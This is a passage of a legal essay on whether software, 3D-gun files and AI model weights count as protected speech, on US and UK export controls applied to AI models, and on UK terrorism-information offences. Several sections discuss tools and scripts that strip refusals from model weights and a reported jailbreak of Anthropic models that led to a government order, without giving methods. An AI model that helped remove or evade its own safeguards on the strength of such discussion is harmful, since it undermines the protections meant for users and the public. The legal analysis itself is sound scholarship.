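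Krause next compared code to flight charts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit treated a mushroom guide as pure expression but likened a flight chart to a compass, a tool that pilots rely on. Krause thought that regulating code raised a question closer to the chart. The comparison is useful, but *Winter* supports it less than she suggests. The plaintiffs had fallen ill after trusting the book and sued its publisher, claiming it was a defective product. The court discussed charts only to explain why earlier rulings on faulty ones did not help the plaintiffs. The case did not raise the question of whether a state could ban accurate charts.

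The company argued, more modestly, that its files are information and that information is speech. It cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to drug marketers. Krause replied that the justices had assumed the records were a mere commodity. They struck down the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The opinion also states that creating and spreading information is speech, but Krause treated that remark as unnecessary to the result and therefore not binding.

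In place of a general rule, the Third Circuit told judges to look at five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how the people who write or run it use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

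*Is Code Protected Speech? (2026)*, a commentary in a University of Richmond law journal, calls this a new five-factor test. The court did not say how much each factor counts, and the list is hard to square with the holding. If only purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, modest evidence that programmers learn from a file should be enough to protect it. If judges must balance the five factors, a file with some expressive use might still be unprotected. The first reading is closer to the holding's wording, but the court did not have to choose between them because there was nothing in the complaint to balance.

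### Why the company lost

The complaint listed file formats without specifying which files were CAD or CAM, or how people used them in printing. Krause could not tell whether the "files concerning" the Liberator were working models or a history of the gun, and the statute would not restrict a history. On expression, the complaint alleged little more than that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. American courts disregard such unsupported conclusions when they decide whether a case may proceed.

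The court therefore left open whether gun files are protected speech. Krause acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. A separate Second Amendment claim failed because nobody alleged that they had tried to print a gun and been unable to.

Each side has described the decision in its own favor. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in court, titled its account *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The title overstates the ruling, because a publisher with a fuller complaint could still show that the First Amendment covers its files, and the state would then have to defend its law. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely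 to technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. That fairly explains why the company lost but omits the new rule, which binds every federal trial judge in the circuit.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection because the court confirmed that code can be speech. This may be right for a company that can pay experts to explain its software in a complaint, but a hobbyist who posts a script will find that requirement much harder to meet.

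A Florida judge has already applied the Third Circuit's five-factor test. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) comes from that case, which is against San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, the judge called its approach "persuasive" and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts.

### The disagreement between appeals courts

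The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10 (Knapp, 2026, *Court affirms computer code used to 3D-print firearms isn't automatically protected speech*). In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores argue that the appeals courts disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit considered function only after finding that the First Amendment covered the code, whereas the Third Circuit considers it at the outset.

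The order matters because the government has to justify its restriction only if the First Amendment covers the code. Otherwise, the publisher's free-speech claim fails before the government has produced any evidence. The practical difference may be small where a law targets what code does, since Corley established that the First Amendment covered the code but still lost when the court reviewed the restriction. But New Jersey has never had to show that its law keeps printed guns out of circulation.

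Blackman and Flores object that the new rule forces people to give an expert technical account of unfamiliar software before they can gather evidence. This is their best practical point, although the trial judge had offered their client a second attempt. They also argue that the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement as speech despite the harm they do, and asks what the state must prove before punishing them. They add that the Court has refused to exclude whole media from First Amendment protection, including films in 1952, the internet in 1997 and video games in 2011.

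These comparisons work well for files that people read or watch. A threat frightens someone who understands it, and a film affects its viewers, but a file that goes straight into a printer can have its effect without anyone understanding it. The lawyers answer that their client's files "do not self-execute", and that making a gun takes additional software, equipment, materials and human judgment. That is a good reason to treat a CAD file like a blueprint, but it is less convincing for CAM files. The petition says only that some CAM files can be prepared for manufacturing equipment, while the complaint describes them as ready for a printer.

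The Third Circuit's decision conflicts with *Junger*, whose reasoning it expressly rejected. Blackman and Flores also claim the support of *Corley*, but that claim is weaker. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered DeCSS because other programmers could read it, and the Third Circuit asked much the same question when it asked who is communicating with whom. The petition also cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that all the circuits to consider the issue agreed that code is speech. But the government had conceded the point, so the court did not have to decide it.

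The justices may also doubt that this is the right case to settle the question. *Junger* was about source code, and the complaint does not show how closely the gun files resemble it. Even under *Junger*, the company would have to identify which of its files New Jersey forbids. The petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey, and the justices could take the case for that reason alone.

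The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that on September 18 New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition. Six days later the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. As of early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The request means that at least one justice wanted to hear from the state, but the Court denies most petitions even after requesting a response.

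### The case against treating weights as speech

None of these decisions concerns model weights, but legal scholars have been arguing about weights since at least 2024. In April of that year, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein responded to civil-society organisations and academics who had warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) prints the source code of a toy model alongside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but the weights are a block of numbers, and even an expert learns nothing from them without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein argued that programmers use source code, but not weights, to explain ideas to each other.

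He would treat code as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, a harder test for a publisher to meet than the Third Circuit's. He also writes that courts have avoided protecting object code, but *Corley* held that the First Amendment covered DeCSS in that form too. This mistake does not damage his main argument, because *Corley* relied on experienced programmers' ability to read object code, and no programmer can read a model's weights.

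Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. Restricting weights could infringe the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. And if someone releases weights as a protest, a court should apply the test from the draft-card case. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool for removing safeguards, objects to a few companies deciding what models may discuss, so he could argue that uploading altered weights was a protest. That argument might not help him much, since the man who burned his draft card lost under the same test.

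On this view, a script that alters a model's weights would have a stronger claim to count as speech. It resembles Daniel Bernstein's encryption program if researchers annotate it and use it to show each other how refusal works, but its function probably outweighs its expression if thousands of people run it with one command without reading it.

Two months later Rozenshtein and two other law professors defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. The governor later vetoed it. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) added that a state may restrict weights because of what they do, even if they also express something. Courts have upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. This argument would also apply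 to altered weights and the script that produced them, provided the law was really aimed at their function. The three also accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

In a conference presentation, *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly conclude that distributing weights is conduct, arguing that weights are "predominantly functional" and that people do not use them to communicate. They also cite security research that treats weights as valuable assets at risk of theft. This adds little to their argument, because a novelist's unpublished manuscript can also be valuable and at risk of theft, and it is still speech.

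Under their reasoning, altered weights get no protection, but a readable script might, since programmers communicate through scripts. The word "predominantly" could conflict with the law in the Third Circuit, where only purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. A researcher who uploads altered weights so that others can check a published result could claim some expressive purpose. The government would reply that the researcher communicates through the paper and that the weights are a tool, like laboratory equipment.

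### The case for strict scrutiny

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, gave the fullest reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights are a condensed record of an enormous body of human writing. Developers choose that writing, and how much each part counts, to shape how the model represents the world. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis concludes that a law on creating or distributing language models should face strict scrutiny.

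Paradis replies to the point about unreadable numbers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either. This is the weakest step in his argument. A CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, so they communicate with the listener through the disc. A model usually produces sentences that no author in its training data wrote and that its developer did not foresee. Paradis recognises that weights are far more abstract than a recording, but says that no existing First Amendment doctrine makes this important. The Third Circuit has since refused to treat data as speech simply because it contains information, which is one answer to him. *Moody* also helps him less than he suggests, because Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system.

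Paradis's theory would have the strange result of protecting model weights, which nobody can read, more than scripts, which programmers can read. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a hand-picked collection of texts has curated something, even if the texts are bomb recipes, so a ban on sharing the resulting weights would face strict scrutiny. Someone who strips out a model's refusals has selected no texts and fits the theory less well, though the underlying model would still be a compilation of speech. A script is an algorithm, and Paradis thinks an algorithm that expresses only how to do something deserves intermediate scrutiny at most.

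To support the lower standard, he says courts have treated instructions as expressive conduct in cases on tax evasion, drug-making and murder for hire. But *Rice* and several of the tax cases allowed liability because the speakers had set out to help people commit crimes, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test to teaching and advice. A readable script may deserve more protection than he gives it, and a prose guide almost certainly does.

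### Whose speech a model's answers are

People also defend model weights by arguing that the models' answers are speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that speech needs a speaker with First Amendment rights, and an AI model has no such rights. Salib argues that the developer isn't the speaker either, since GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had nothing to say. Nor is the user, since users ask questions to get answers they haven't already thought of.

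Salib applies this to fine-tuning. In his view, someone who tunes a model to reflect Buddhist values is like a parent who teaches a child to be kind, and the child's later words are not the parent's speech. Likewise, if a person removes a model's safeguards and the model then produces bomb-making instructions, those instructions are not that person's speech. Salib leaves open whether fine-tuning itself might be expressive, but he is inclined to compare rating a model's answers in training to a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake part.

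Salib thinks the remaining interests, those of people who want to read the answers or use the model to help them write, are real but weak when the speaker has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The law professor Cass Sunstein thinks the result depended on the government's special powers over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation over communist publications. The organiser already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own.

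*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) weighs against Salib's argument. Congress had required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and the Court struck down the requirement to protect the recipients. Outside immigration, readers may therefore have a stronger claim to receive speech from an unprotected speaker than Salib suggests.

Salib's argument weakens one defence of altered weights, but it does not justify banning a script, because such a ban restricts what a person publishes. This is true even if an AI coding agent wrote the script. Salib accepts that people who review a model's output and choose to post it make it their own speech.

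### Protection without calling weights speech

The sceptics have the better argument about ordinary releases of weights, because people do not use weights to explain anything to each other. But Paradis identifies a serious danger when he describes how Chinese officials audit models to make sure they express approved ideas. If American courts applied no First Amendment test to weights, a state could try something similar by banning models trained on political views it opposes.

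Courts can use *Sorrell* to prevent this without deciding that weights are speech. As Krause read the case, the Supreme Court struck down a law meant to suppress a viewpoint even though it assumed that the regulated records were a mere commodity. A ban on models that favour a political party should fail for the same reason, but a ban on weights that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves should not, because it targets what the model does. The hardest case is a ban on weights that answer questions about explosives. Such a law favours no political opinion, but the government is still concerned with what the answers tell people.

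In the Third Circuit, purely functional code has no First Amendment protection, and anyone who challenges a restriction on code must plead specific facts showing that the restricted use communicates ideas to people. The Sixth Circuit treats all source code as covered by the First Amendment and considers its function afterwards. In either circuit, a court that finds the code covered may still uphold a law aimed at what the code does.

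## Export controls applied to AI models in 2025 and 2026

New Jersey's gun-file law punishes people after they distribute a file, whereas export rules require permission before anyone sends certain things abroad. Export rules can also apply to information that no criminal law forbids. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which once licensed encryption software, used these rules to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models after a report that researchers had got past the models' safeguards. The order did not restrict the research, and the department's regulations currently exempt most published guides.

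### When instructions count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology" as well as goods. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's export-control office (DTSA), reproduces the regulations' definition of technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. The information can take any form, including manuals and conversation. Under a note to the definition, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information about the new design is technology for producing it. On a literal reading, a recipe for altering a model's weights is therefore technology for a new model.

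Under the "deemed export" rule in BIS's *Part 734*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and a release can be spoken or written. A researcher in Boston who explains an unpublished fine-tuning method to a visiting Brazilian student may therefore have exported it to Brazil. The rule does not apply to object code.

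Most such exports need no licence. BIS requires one only for certain items, destinations, recipients or intended uses. Its control list includes technology for various weapons and some hacking software, but has no entry for methods of removing a model's safeguards. Unlisted information usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is intended for a prohibited use. A separate rule covers Americans anywhere in the world who support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or some military-intelligence work. An American who privately helped a foreign weapons programme alter a model could break that rule even if the method was unlisted.

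A model's answers can be controlled as well. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the definitions depend on what information is for, so whether an engineer or a model wrote it doesn't matter. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several types of military equipment, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information, in at least one category, that an expert thought the State Department's separate arms rules would probably control. Nobody built anything to check the answers.

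This matters most to a company that sells access to an altered model, such as Abliteration. Just Security argues that the exporter is whoever deploys the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if it never meant the model to give such answers.

### The exclusion for published information

The regulations do not apply to published information, with no general exception for dangerous content, so they do not cover most guides. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes posting it on a public website, placing it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript,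 dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers and other researchers, provided they intend it to become public if accepted.

A neighbouring provision excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exclusion applies only while they intend to publish, so BIS treats any results they decide to withhold as subject to the rules again.

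Under the two provisions, someone who posts a guide to the whole world is exempt, but a researcher who sends the same guide only to vetted colleagues abroad, and never plans to publish it, may not be. A website that releases altered weights only to approved applicants would probably not qualify either, and the exclusion covers private advice only when it repeats what is already public. The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep secrets from foreign governments, since information already on the internet is no longer secret, but it is poorly suited to a danger that grows as more people get the information.

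The exclusion has two exceptions. The first, a remnant of the rules Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s, keeps some published encryption software controlled until its publisher meets certain conditions. The second, which BIS added in 2020, covers files for producing a gun or its frame or receiver. These files stay controlled if someone posts them online in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A drawing or written explanation of the same gun still counts as published information.

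BIS could model an AI rule on the gun exception and keep controlling scripts that are ready to run against a model's weights, while leaving papers and prose guides alone. It could act quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the usual duty to ask for public comment. BIS can therefore change the exclusion, and a publisher who lost it would have to rely on the First Amendment or on a clause in the Act that protects some informational materials.

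The Commerce Department's exclusion for published information does not apply under other export regimes. The State Department's arms rules have a narrower exclusion, which covers information published through listed channels such as bookshops, libraries and some university research. Someone who posted a training dataset containing missile designs might meet the Commerce Department's test and still break the arms rules.

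### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, a week before the administration left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list as a type of technology. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, more than any known open-weight model had used. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen allies and partners. Officials would have reviewed most other applications with a presumption of refusal.

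BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full abilities permanently. BIS also noted that having the weights makes it easier to remove safeguards. It placed no new limits on access through a website or programming interface, and presented this as the safer way for foreigners to use the best models.

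The rule exempted any model whose weights were already published. BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now, and it mentioned small research groups that study model safety. People could also fine-tune published models without bringing them under control, unless the further training used more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. Removing safeguards takes a minute fraction of that, so the rule would have left open-weight models uncontrolled even after their safeguards were removed. BIS apparently meant the allowance for beneficial uses, but it based the limit on the amount of computing and not on the purpose of the fine-tuning.

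Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later concluded that the announcement was not a final action, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. The formal repeal seems to have come only that November, in a rule mainly about chips. An investment newsletter reported it on December 2 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

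### The June 2026 directive

The next attempt to apply export controls targeted one company, Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited some cybersecurity work, including finding software flaws. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and it was available to fewer customers. Researchers at Amazon then used prompts to get information about security vulnerabilities, and their findings reached the government. Anthropic said officials had told it that a jailbreak prompted the attempt.

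On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than sort users by nationality, and kept its older models running.

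Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe AI, but said it should do so through a transparent statutory process. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written reasons. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). This is plausible, since determined testers get past some safeguards on nearly every model.

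Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, disputed that there had been a jailbreak. She had read the findings, which Anthropic showed her, and called them "Defense Oriented Prompting", the sort of work people do to find and fix flaws. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government. Moussouris may well be right about the researchers' purpose, but that would not fully address the government's concern about what the model would do for whoever used the prompt next. A prompt that helps a defender find a flaw can also help an attacker find it.

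Access to the models later returned. That ended the disruption without settling whether the order was lawful.

### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

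The essay's main objection is that a person who uses a model receives no technology, because they never see the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 BIS said that the possibility of access is not a release, because it reveals nothing, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. On this reading, the department could stop Anthropic from showing weights to foreign employees but could not stop a foreign student in Ohio from asking Fable 5 a question.

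The department might answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. This reply is strong for users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. The stronger argument for users abroad is that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The 2025 rule supports this argument, since BIS then treated access through a programming interface as an alternative to exporting weights.

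The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Fable 5 might fall within the exclusion for published information because so many people used it. Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, and an answer to one customer is not available to the public. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, a lawsuit filed on June 23, the plaintiff argues among other things that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the President's emergency sanctions powers. The department invoked the export statute instead, but that statute generally bars it from controlling items that the sanctions law protects. The argument depends on whether a model that customers can only query counts as informational material.

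Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that weights are generally not speech, has suggested that controls could instead rest on a model's individual answers, which might be technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether the user receives anything, but it would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter restricted entire models.

EFF objects on free-speech grounds. It argues that people need good software tools to speak and organise, and that the government had no sound reason to single out these models when others could do similar cyber work. Other companies were only encouraged to submit models for testing 30 days before release. EFF also suspects retaliation, because the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic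 surveillance. If a court found that officials meant to punish Anthropic for its public stance, the order would be unconstitutional even if weights are not speech. EFF does not claim to have proved that motive and accepts that the order may have been a misguided security measure.

The procedure is the easiest part to challenge. Courts have required definite standards and prompt judicial review when officials license expression. Here, a confidential letter took effect at once and set no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. The 2018 export statute also exempts such decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, although people can still bring constitutional claims. These defects would decide the case only if a court first accepted that the licence was closely tied to expression. That connection is less obvious for a commercial chatbot service than for Bernstein's paper.

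### The position of someone who publishes a jailbreak

The June order gave the government no power over the people who found the jailbreak. Under the current regulations, anyone who posts a jailbreak or a guide publicly, without restricting further distribution, has published it. Published material falls outside the regulations, and an "is informed" notice only adds a licence requirement for things they already cover. The risk is greater before publication, so a researcher who shares a method privately with foreign colleagues should either be able to show a real intention to publish it or check whether they need a licence.

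The episode also showed that a report of a jailbreak can lead the government to withdraw the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned on X that companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, Ma reported. The order would have achieved little with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall released weights.

### The dispute over open-weight models

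Officials turned to open-weight models that summer. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that some in the administration suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export law is poorly suited to this because it controls what leaves the country, and these models were coming in. The government has separate emergency powers over foreign technology, designed for imports.

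Much of the industry objected, and on July 24 well over a hundred companies and groups, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, keep markets competitive, and give defenders models as capable as those attackers use. They admitted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms instead of a ban. The signatories also include Amazon, whose researchers had prompted the June order, but not Anthropic.

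The campaign seems to have worked. By August the government had set up a voluntary safety review for new models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks this exemption goes too far. He wants the government to test open models like any others and ban those that fail. Critics say testing is pointless when users can strip the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. The comparison is weak, since developers of closed models can shut accounts. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed, since some people will use them that way.

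He is more persuasive on enforcement. A ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which most people depend on to find or run big models, though it could not recall copies already on private machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls would be least effective against small models, which run on a laptop.

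The government has since gone back to controlling hardware. BIS (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies in restricted countries from renting advanced chips through data centres elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, among others. These requirements could make it harder for such companies to train large models. Altering a model takes far less computing power than training a large one, and the repeal of the 2025 rule removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

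### Export law in the United Kingdom

Parliament wrote a protection for researchers and publishers into the statute itself. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers make orders that control the transfer of technology by any means, including email and speech. While the bill was going through Parliament, academics including the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson warned that ministers could use it to license ordinary scientific conversation. Section 8 was the result. It forbids ministers to make an order that restricts any of three activities, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary:

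1. communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research;
2. making information generally available to the public;
3. communicating information that is already generally available to the public.

The second of these is the most useful to someone who publishes a model-modification guide, because it protects making something public, whether or not the publisher is a scientist. The British control lists also exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, in terms close to those of the American exclusion. An American official can narrow that exclusion by amending a regulation, whereas a British minister who wanted to control publication would first have to satisfy section 8.

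British law also has no general version of the deemed export rule. Its controls mostly apply when technology leaves the country, although they can cover a transfer within Britain if the supplier knows the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The government instead vets many foreign students before they begin sensitive postgraduate courses. It would therefore find it hard to justify applying a letter like the one Anthropic received to foreign users already in Britain.

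Section 8 has limits. The minister decides what is necessary, based on the circumstances when the order is made, and a court reviewing that decision would probably defer on national security. The section does not protect private advice on an unpublished method unless the advice is part of ordinary scientific research. It also leaves unclear whether "information" includes a file of weights. Most importantly, it restrains only export orders, so it gives no defence to a person whose publication breaks the criminal law. A publisher could also challenge an export order under Article 10. The Human Rights Act is stronger against such an order than against a statute, because a court can usually quash an incompatible order made by a minister.

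The US Commerce Department's export controls currently do not cover information that anyone may obtain and pass on, except for some encryption software and ready-to-use gun files. Sharing unpublished instructions can count as an export even when the recipient is in the United States, but it requires a licence only if a particular control applies. UK ministers may use export orders to restrict scientific communication or publication only when necessary and only to the extent necessary.

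## UK offences on terrorist manuals and hacking tools

Section 8 of the Export Control Act is no defence to a criminal charge, and British law criminalises some information that American law would not. A person in Britain can go to prison for owning a bomb-making manual, even if they never planned an attack or showed it to anybody. Parliament defines the offence, often with a defence for people who had a good reason. Much of the argument about free expression is about whether that defence applies, and courts do not begin by asking whether the manual is protected speech.

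### Owning a manual

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing or committing terrorism. Terrorism means serious violence, serious damage or certain other grave acts, including serious disruption of an electronic system. The action must also be intended to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15.

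A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence. Since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as examples. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, settled the meaning of the offence in *R v G* and *R v J* (2009). G was a prisoner with a serious mental illness who had collected information about explosives and drawn up plans to bomb a local army centre. He said he did this to provoke the prison officers. J had pleaded guilty to four counts under section 58 but, according to the barristers' chambers 5KBW, withdrew his pleas because the Court of Appeal had just given a ruling more favourable to defendants in *R v K* (2008).

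In *K*, the Court of Appeal said that even a seriously criminal reason could be a reasonable excuse if the defendant was not trying to assist terrorism, according to a later judgment published by the National Archives. A plan to blow open a safe could therefore have qualified. The Lords overruled this, pointing out that Parliament had included a purpose requirement in section 57, which punishes possessing an article for a terrorist purpose, but not in section 58. According to Inner Temple Library's *R v G; R v J* (2009), the excuse must be objectively reasonable, and neither G's wish to annoy the officers nor his illness qualified.

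The Lords were stricter with the prosecution about what kind of information counts. *K v Regina* had already established that the document must offer practical assistance, so one that only encourages terrorism falls outside section 58. The Lords added that the information must by its very nature be designed to give that assistance, and must therefore call for an explanation. A street atlas doesn't count, even though it could help a bomber, because people use street atlases every day. Information about where to get explosives can count even though a bank robber might want it too. A later Court of Appeal judgment, published by the National Archives, distinguishes a document of practical use to a terrorist from one "of general use to any person".

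This test for dual-use information is odd because it depends on the character of the document, not on how many of its readers are dangerous. A chemistry reference book falls outside the offence because of the kind of book it is, even if many bomb-makers own a copy. But the Lords did not say how to classify a document with both everyday and sinister uses, so much of that decision is left to the jury.

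Two prosecutions over *The Anarchist Cookbook*, an American collection of recipes for explosives and drugs first published in 1971, show how much can depend on a defendant's excuse for having the material. Joshua Walker, who had fought with a Kurdish militia against Islamic State, had printed part of the book for a student society's role-playing game. A jury acquitted him in 2017. Ben John, a student in Leicester, had the book in a huge collection of far-right and other material, and a jury convicted him in 2021. The trial judge suspended his sentence and told him to read Dickens and Austen, but the Court of Appeal replaced the suspended sentence with two years in prison. Juries do not give reasons, but since both cases involved the same book, Walker's jury probably acquitted him because it accepted his account of why he had it.

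Because purpose is irrelevant, prosecutors can use section 58 against people who are not terrorists. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in 2024. The authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism, but a court convicted him under section 58 of possessing an Al Qaeda training manual. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who has access to secret material and reports to Parliament each year. He also warned that offences of this type tend to spread. The government had put a version of section 58 into a bill on organised immigration crime, where no independent reviewer would monitor its use.

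Dinesson (2022), in *(Un)reasonable excuses*, argues for reforming section 58, focusing on how it treats autistic people. She contrasts it with the law on explosives, where the Supreme Court held in *R v Copeland* (2020) that experimenting out of personal interest could be a lawful reason to make or possess them. It is hard to see why having an explosive should be easier to excuse than having the instructions for making one. Her concern is practical, since Hall found autism and poor mental health "remarkably widespread" among terrorism offenders.

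### Passing a manual on

Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers selling, lending, giving away or electronically transmitting a terrorist publication, and running a service that lets others obtain one. A publication qualifies if readers are likely to take it as encouragement to commit terrorism. It also qualifies if it is likely to be useful for terrorism and some readers are likely to understand that it is there "wholly or mainly" for that use. The maximum sentence is again 15 years.

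Under section 2, the distributor must intend to encourage or assist terrorism or be reckless about doing so, meaning that they see the risk and unreasonably take it. Unlike under section 58, the jury must consider the circumstances of distribution, so the same page of chemistry could be lawful in a university library and criminal in a chat group for would-be attackers. A distributor who clearly does not endorse the material has a defence to a charge of reckless encouragement, but not to a charge based on practical instructions.

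Terence Brown's case is the closest British equivalent to the Paladin Press case. Brown, from Portsmouth, sold CDs of bomb-making and poison recipes through a website, under a title borrowed from *The Anarchist Cookbook*. In 2011 a jury convicted him of offences under both sections, and he received three years in prison. His motive was money, as Paladin's probably was, but a seller who recklessly helps terrorists is guilty under section 2 whatever his motive.

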